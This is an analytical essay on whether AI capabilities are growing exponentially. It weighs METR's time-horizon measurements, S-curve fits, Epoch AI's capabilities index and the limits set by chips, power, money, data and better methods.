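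The choice of curve makes a large difference when a job needs high reliability. For a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model gives a 99 percent horizon of about 35 minutes, while METR's curve, with β at 0.86, gives about 12 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects 99 percent horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, which follow similar trends to each other.

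The failure rate may be less constant for people than for agents. In METR's data, the people it hired succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. They may have been better than agents at catching their own mistakes. The data also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern because the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

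### How uncertain the longest horizons are

METR has the least data on tasks as long as those the leading models can now complete. The tasks behind its earlier estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set has few very long tasks, METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them, and models had solved nearly everything else.

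Cotra still concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is near that upper figure.

The human timings are another source of error, since METR calculates a task's length only from people who finished it. On tasks longer than 30 seconds, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. People who give up on a task would probably have taken longer than those who finish, so the recorded lengths are likely too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

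The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

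SWE-bench Verified shows how much this kind of error can matter. Its developers had experts estimate how long each software repair would take. Using those estimates, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. The experts had underestimated how long METR's contractors would need for the easiest repairs, which made weak models look weaker than they were and progress look faster.

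Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons within that range may be due more to the tasks than to improvements in the models. This effect cannot explain growth beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

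### From well-defined tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, come with complete instructions and have answers a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though from very different starting levels. It expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

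The people METR timed were also new to each project. On problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Models tested on these problems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour horizon as work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes.

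In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's trend badly misrepresents real work. He compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons Naam estimates from capability scores on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the leading models of September 2026, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

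The factor of 133 is probably too high, because it is based on an extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. If the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth of the 50 percent one, a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent corresponds to 8 hours at 80 percent, which is still 40 times OpenAI's figure.

Familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would take, the 5- to 18-fold difference in time between contractors and maintainers applies. Some tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible as described. If one in ten were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which on METR's curve cuts the horizon by a factor of 2.2. Together, the two effects would shorten the horizon by a factor of 11 to 40. They could account for most of the gap, but only if the effect of familiarity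 is near the top of its range.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. If success falls with task length about as steeply as on METR's tasks, the horizon grew 3.4-fold in those seven months, doubling every four months. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents during that time, so neither comparison is precise. Even so, agents can be much less useful in real work than METR's figures suggest and still improve at a rate similar to METR's trend.

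Work that requires judgement is a harder test. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. The researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, and the models graded the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks done by Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

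These results are consistent with the exponential trend on tasks that a program can check, but they limit what we can conclude from it. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so METR's original set may have measured models where their training helped them most. If judgement improves at the same rate from a lower level, the difference is only a delay. METR would have to repeat these tests on several generations of models to find out whether it does, because the current results come from a single date.

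### What longer tasks cost to run

Longer horizons are worth less if developers achieved them by spending far more on each attempt. Longer tasks need more tokens, and each token costs more to produce as the context grows. Reasoning adds to the cost. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, R1 could add up far more numbers than V3, but only by writing out its working. Taking a majority vote among several attempts barely helped, so running more copies of a model was a poor substitute for longer reasoning.

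METR sets a limit on tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens to show what it could do. The horizon therefore measures what a model can achieve with a generous budget rather than at a fixed cost. METR also observes that agents work several times faster than people, but a fast agent can still be expensive.

A high failure rate also raises the cost of automating a task, and on very long tasks failed attempts can account for most of that cost. On the half-life model, an agent has a one-in-sixteen chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon, so it would need 16 full attempts on average, or 64 horizons' worth of work. If someone could check the work after each quarter and have the agent redo only a quarter that failed, each quarter would take two attempts on average, and the total would fall to eight horizons' worth. Tasks with reliable checks along the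 way are therefore much cheaper to automate than tasks that can only be judged at the end.

Checking an agent's work also costs money. Suppose a person charges $4,000 for a 40-hour task, and an agent succeeds half the time at $200 per attempt. The agent needs two attempts on average, which cost $400. If someone paid $100 an hour spends four hours checking each attempt, that adds $800, and the total of $1,200 is still much less than the person would charge. If each attempt cost $2,000, the total would be $4,800 and the agent would not be worth using, even though its time horizon would be the same.

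Rising costs per attempt would not by themselves show that developers had produced the trend by spending more, because the tasks are also getting longer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold a year, so the cost of an attempt at a task of that length could also grow tenfold a year without raising the cost per hour of human work. Each hour would become more expensive to automate only if the cost per attempt grew faster than the horizon. METR's page on time horizons gives success rates but no cost per attempt, so readers cannot tell from its trend whether costs have grown that fast. METR could test this by running older and newer models on the same tasks with the same budget in dollars.

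## Whether the data show an exponential, an S-curve or a change of pace

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the early part of an S-curve looks the same. A rumour spreads exponentially through a school while almost nobody has heard it, then slows down as it runs out of new listeners. The standard formula for this kind of growth is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

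y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

K is the ceiling, and τ is the time constant, which sets the pace. The inflection point, t₀, is where the curve has reached half of K and begins to flatten. Well before t₀, the curve almost coincides with the exponential K·e^((t − t₀)/τ). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential shows that it falls short of the exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached.

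| Time | Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time, if it began at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3τ before inflection | 5% | 7.3 months |
| 2τ before | 12% | 7.9 months |
| 1τ before | 27% | 9.6 months |
| At inflection | 50% | 14 months |
| 1τ after | 73% | 26 months |

For a horizon that doubles every seven months, τ is about ten months. Twenty months before the inflection point, the logistic curve would be only 12 percent below the exponential. METR's margins of error are far too wide to detect that gap. Even at the inflection point, the curves differ only by a factor of two. The gap is even harder to see in practice because an analyst fits both curves to the same points, which brings the exponential closer to the logistic curve.

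The doubling time helps distinguish these curves, because it is constant on an exponential and can only lengthen on a logistic curve. In METR's data it has shortened from about seven months to about four since 2024, which is evidence against both a single exponential and a single logistic curve since 2019. The remaining possibilities are a combination of several curves or a change of pace at some point.

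### A turning point in June 2025?

The best-developed case for an S-curve is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that such a curve would not reach its inflection point until far in the future, but this one reached it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The three researchers also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

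The logistic curve fits the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential. But the comparison favours the logistic curve because it has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and because the error is measured in minutes. The logistic curve was fitted to minimise error in minutes, while METR minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon.

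Measuring error in minutes gives early models almost no weight. A curve that put GPT-2's two-second horizon at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but add less than 1 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% would add 188. The logistic curve therefore mostly describes the few models released since late 2024. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

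Their second model splits the horizon into two components:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling drove the early growth until it was limited by its costs, and reasoning took over soon enough that the combined growth looks like one exponential. Growth would end in 2026 unless there were a further breakthrough.

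Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all the components grow together, so the product grows exponentially. The growth rate drops each time a component levels off, and the product is flat after the last one does. Growth in such a product can only slow down, which does not match the faster pace since 2024. The fitted model can match it because the factor 1 + γ₂·r stays at 1 until reasoning is introduced and then adds a new source of growth.

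### How those curves did

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The fitted curve has its inflection point in June 2025, when it must have been below the time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 two months later. Its ceiling is therefore about four and a half hours at most, and later models have gone well past that.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
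|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 h |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quoted the figure for Opus 4.5 a month before the paper appeared. The next three figures come from an encyclopedia article, *METR*. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the day after the date on the paper, and even the low end of the margin of error for its horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. METR has changed its task set since producing the data that Ge and colleagues used, but its January revision left most results within their earlier margins. The forecast that the horizon had already passed its turning point was wrong.

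The two-component model did better, but it also failed. Ge and colleagues expected its forecast to stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. At a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 grows to about seven hours by that date. A logistic component can at most double after its inflection point, so if base models had levelled off by then, the ceiling would be around 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is nearly three times that ceiling.

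The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was also far too low, as Opus 4.6 passed the level forecast for July in February. A four-month doubling time came much closer, giving about 31 hours for November 2026. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate does not show that slowdown yet, as growth is again about tenfold a year.

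These failures don't rule out an S-curve, because anyone can refit the curve with a later inflection point or add a third component for the improvement in pretraining in 2026. A model that gains a component whenever growth continues will always fit the past, but it is useful for forecasting only if someone specifies the number of components in advance. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

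### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, covers more than the software tasks behind METR's horizons and draws on dozens of benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and an average would reward a model for skipping the hard ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, using a method from educational testing called item response theory:

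score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. This works as long as enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, for example, the formula gives a model with a capability of 140 a score of 50 percent, one with 145 a score of 73 percent and one with 150 a score of 88 percent. The index counts the steps from 50 to 73 percent and from 73 to 88 percent equally, because each is a 5-point gain in capability. This corrects for the flattening of benchmark scores as models approach full marks, which would otherwise make any advance look like an S-curve.

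Epoch AI analyzed models up to December 2025 and found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast in the previous two years as in the two before. It estimated that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. METR's horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, in October 2024.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass close to any set of points, so a good fit to known data proves little. Cross-validation tests a curve on data left out of the fit. Suppose four record scores at half-year intervals are 120, 122, 126 and 132. A straight line fitted to the first three predicts 128.7 for the fourth, while a quadratic predicts 132, the correct score. If the fourth score had been 128, the line's prediction would have been closer, even though the quadratic passes exactly through the first three points.

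Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats this test as the data grow. For the ECI, it first fits each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicts the later scores. It then adds the next model, refits the curve and predicts again. The main measure is the prediction error over the following six months. The eight candidate curves include a single straight line, two lines that meet at a break, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

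Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On all measures except the WeirdML index, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not commit to a precise rate. The conclusion held when it prepared the data in four different ways, for instance by using only the main releases of three companies.

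WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which developers have recently trained them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. But the three measures that did speed up all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may not carry over to other work.

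Epoch AI also chose the candidates already knowing that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to give them a separate line. The test therefore supports the claim that reasoning models changed the pace, but it makes the change look more predictable than it was.

None of the eight candidates levels off. The slowest assumes a constant pace, and Epoch AI did not let the quadratic bend downwards. Only the two candidates made of separate lines could have shown a slowdown. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it was not designed to test whether the faster trend is now flattening.

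More recent scores are better evidence of whether progress is slowing. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on the ECI, all within 2.2 points of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. If the trend had begun to flatten, the latest records would be below the line, but the last three are slightly above it. Epoch AI extends the line to about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 165 to 175. A best score of only 163 at that point would be the first clear sign of a slowdown on this index.

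### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. If the date is right, something other than reasoning models must have started the acceleration. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they trained models to reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a model without long reasoning.

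The date of the break may also be a product of the method, because fitting two lines that have to meet rules out a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for other models is at 132.6. The gap is 4.7 points and the slopes differ by 7.7 points a year, so the lines would cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, if the reasoning line were extended back. A fit without a jump would therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

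An early break is therefore weak evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Part of the apparent speedup since April 2024 may be a single jump in September, which also matters for forecasts.

### Did each company speed up once?

The trend in best scores combines the work of several companies, which can hide how each one progressed. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, about a year apart, through the same change.

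One-time speedups at different companies can look like steady acceleration when they are averaged. Suppose three companies each improve by 7 points a year and then double their pace, one in 2024, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Their average rate climbs from 7 to 9.3, then 11.7, then 14. An analyst might fit a curve that keeps getting steeper, although each company sped up only once and the average stops rising after 2026.

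Epoch AI's scores for individual models broadly support the argument. Anthropic's models gained 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 18 if measured to Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's models gained 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and between 12 and 17 a year after that, depending on which later model is used as the endpoint. The margins of error make these rates rough, but only Anthropic's rose fairly clearly in late 2025.

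Anthropic was also catching up. In August 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 144.4, while GPT-5 scored 150. By June 2026 Anthropic held the record with Fable 5, but that model was only half a point above the existing trend for record-setters. A company that is catching up improves faster than the field without speeding up the field's overall progress. Todd suggested this explanation in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on the company's own index but was only on trend on Epoch AI's.

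### What METR saw inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, it reported a 1.9-fold speed-up in the year since October 2025 compared with the 19 months before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

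The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point that is too low.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models kept improving too quickly for that, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In the charts that dprkay redrew from METR's data, the slope is still steeper after a jump at Mythos than before it. Anthropic's pace therefore seems to have risen, but to less than double its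 earlier rate if Mythos was partly a jump.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of the start. Readers can't weigh the two accounts properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

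A year of data after the break is too little to distinguish a single late change in pace from a pace that keeps rising, especially since a straight line and a gentle upward curve differ by only a few points on this index.

### The problem of the vertical axis

The leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year, while their time horizons as measured by METR have grown exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months. Both measures describe much the same progress, with each doubling of the time horizon corresponding to about four points on the ECI. Whether AI progress appears linear or exponential therefore depends on which measure is used.

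The size of the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, depends on how it is measured. The time horizon rose from just under five hours to 12. That gain of about seven hours is larger than the total gain from all earlier language models. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the gain was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

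Capability, unlike temperature, has no physical unit that makes equal steps on a scale mean equal amounts. The ECI's steps are equal only because Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped formula. Another formula might fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale. Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit, but a task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, then steady gains in the difficulty of the tasks models can do will appear as exponential growth in their time horizons.

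One can still argue for measuring progress in hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour. If a model that can do twice as much work at a stretch is worth twice as much, the exponential is the right description. But a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into value, which also depends on the model's reliability and the effort of checking its work.

Some findings do not depend on the choice of scale. If one model is better than another, it is better on any reasonable scale. If the rate of progress changes abruptly without a jump in level, smoothly stretching the scale changes neither the date of the break nor the ratio between the rates just before and just after it. The claim that progress doubled its pace in 2024 therefore depends less on the scale than the claim that progress is exponential.

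Even a sharp break can be an artefact if the measuring scale changes at that point. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training models in. If these tests separate models more sharply than the older ones, and the index doesn't fully correct for it, the same real improvement will produce a larger rise in the index. METR's original task set has a similar change, from single steps of up to 30 seconds to tasks of a minute or more. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, so progress might appear to speed up as models move from one kind to the other.

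Three measures sped up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses some of the same tests as the ECI, and Anthropic's index applies the same method to a partly different set of benchmarks. METR uses its own tasks, but they reward the same programming skills and could be distorted in the same way.

Benchmark makers also replace tests that have become too easy with ones that should be hard but not impossible for the next few models. dprkay suggests that this could push an index towards a straight line whatever the real trend is. Evaluators could check this by running models from 2023 to 2026 on one new set of tasks that covers a wide range of difficulty and that no developer has trained for. The scale would still have no natural unit, but a change in the tests could no longer explain a break in 2024.

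## How long compute, data, money and better methods can keep growing

When progress will slow depends on what developers can still add, so a curve fitted to past scores cannot show it. Since 2012 they have added chips, text, money and better methods, each with its own growth rate and limit.

### Chips and electricity

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown nearly 400 million-fold in the 14 years since AlexNet. Developers could sustain this growth because early training runs used a negligible share of the world's chips.

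Growth in the supply of chips has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

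If training runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips rises by 64 percent a year. Starting from a 5 percent share, the largest run would need all of the chips after six years. Growth in the largest runs therefore has to fall towards 2.5-fold a year, unless chip capacity grows faster or companies let each run last much longer. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, increasing compute 2.5-fold a year removes 13 percent of the avoidable error each year, compared with 19 percent if compute grows fourfold.

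Companies can put off this adjustment by gathering their chips in fewer places. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By June 2025 a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had three times as much.

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing capacity as more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grows 1.4-fold, demand for power will grow 1.8-fold a year and reach about 180 gigawatts in 2031, more than a third of the average electricity use of the United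 States. Supplying that much is physically possible, but power plants and grid connections take years to build, so electricity is more likely to slow the growth than to end it.

Chip factories are a similar limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put AI's share of factory capacity at about 15 percent in May 2025, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings. Assuming the same factory output provides 1.4 times as much computing each year, AI would need all existing capacity by late 2028. New factories would delay that date. Redwood Research expects growth in compute to slow by around 2029, because either factories or investment will fall short, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

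Smaller bottlenecks can appear sooner. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was short of packaging equipment, which mounts a processor beside stacks of fast memory. Its chairman expected the shortage to last about 18 months. Sales of AI chips kept growing while TSMC expanded its packaging lines.

### Money

Money may limit growth before manufacturing capacity does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests. A company whose capital spending exceeds it has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

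The cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 1.9-fold a year. Suppose the five companies' spending now equals their cash flow and also grows 1.9-fold a year, while their cash flow grows by 20 percent a year. After two years, they would be spending 2.5 times their cash flow and would need to get 60 percent of the money elsewhere. Some investors are already betting against this growth. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that hedge funds' bets against power companies tied to AI were at the 99th percentile of the past five years.

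If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.3-fold a year. By the same scaling law, this would remove only 4 percent of the avoidable error each year. How long budgets can grow depends largely on revenue, which depends on how useful the models become. A forecast that money will run out therefore partly assumes that the models will be less useful than expected, so it isn't independent evidence that they will be.

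### Text and its substitutes

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. In 2024, Llama-3 8B was trained on about a twentieth of that stock. If training data grows as the square root of compute, quadrupling compute each year doubles the text needed each year, so training would require the entire stock in a little over four years.

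Some developers may be close to the limit now. Patel and Han write that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule gives, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens.

Pretraining could continue for a while after developers had used up the text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as fresh text would. Developers can also select better text, and much of the recent improvement has come from this. But most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can only help so much. Strict selection also leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times, which works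 worse than using a larger collection of lower quality.

Synthetic data, text written by other models, has no such limit on quantity. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but hardly anyone tests for that. Part of Qwen3's apparent advantage comes from training text that more closely matches the tests.

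Whether synthetic text can replace fresh human text is much less certain. Patel and Han did not test this, but they see no particular reason to expect it to fail. If it does fail, they think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall. A model can improve easily by copying a stronger one, but the strongest model has none to copy. Training it on its own answers requires some way to separate the good ones from the bad.

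Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software, reinforcement learning can train models without more human-written text. Developers then need tasks and checkers more than text, and they can buy both to make up for the shortage of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. For work without a reliable check, developers still depend on what people have written or are willing to grade.

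### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much compute it took to reach in different years. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet's accuracy at classifying photographs. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved every 15 or 16 months.

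Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold reduction in total. The later estimates that Epoch AI collected are mostly between a 3-fold and a 20-fold reduction a year, with margins of error that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

The estimates vary so much because companies seldom publish their training compute, and a trend may be based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Statistical estimates avoid such absurd results, but some assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given date. The true rate could be as much as nine times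 slower once this is corrected.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly saving | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Small language models, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
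| Recent models including post-training (guess in Epoch AI's essay) | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The last figure has an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and its author says it could change from day to day. It is the only figure in the table that fully counts post-training, the source of much recent progress.

Multiplying the savings from separate improvements overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Those savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together saved only 7.9-fold. Patel and Han report savings of 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better models, which multiply to 44-fold, but their yearly rate for both together compounds to about 15-fold over the six years.

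### Savings that appear only in large runs

With small models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold saving out of the 22,000-fold total, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested. To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back at every earlier token directly and is the basis of GPT-2 and its successors.

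The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If the trend is extended to the compute used in 2023, it needs 352 times less. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had, reduces the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. Some smaller improvements bring the total reduction to 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the new division of compute account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

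The explanation is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures depend on extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would change the result considerably. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so a well-tuned one might also do better than the curve suggests.

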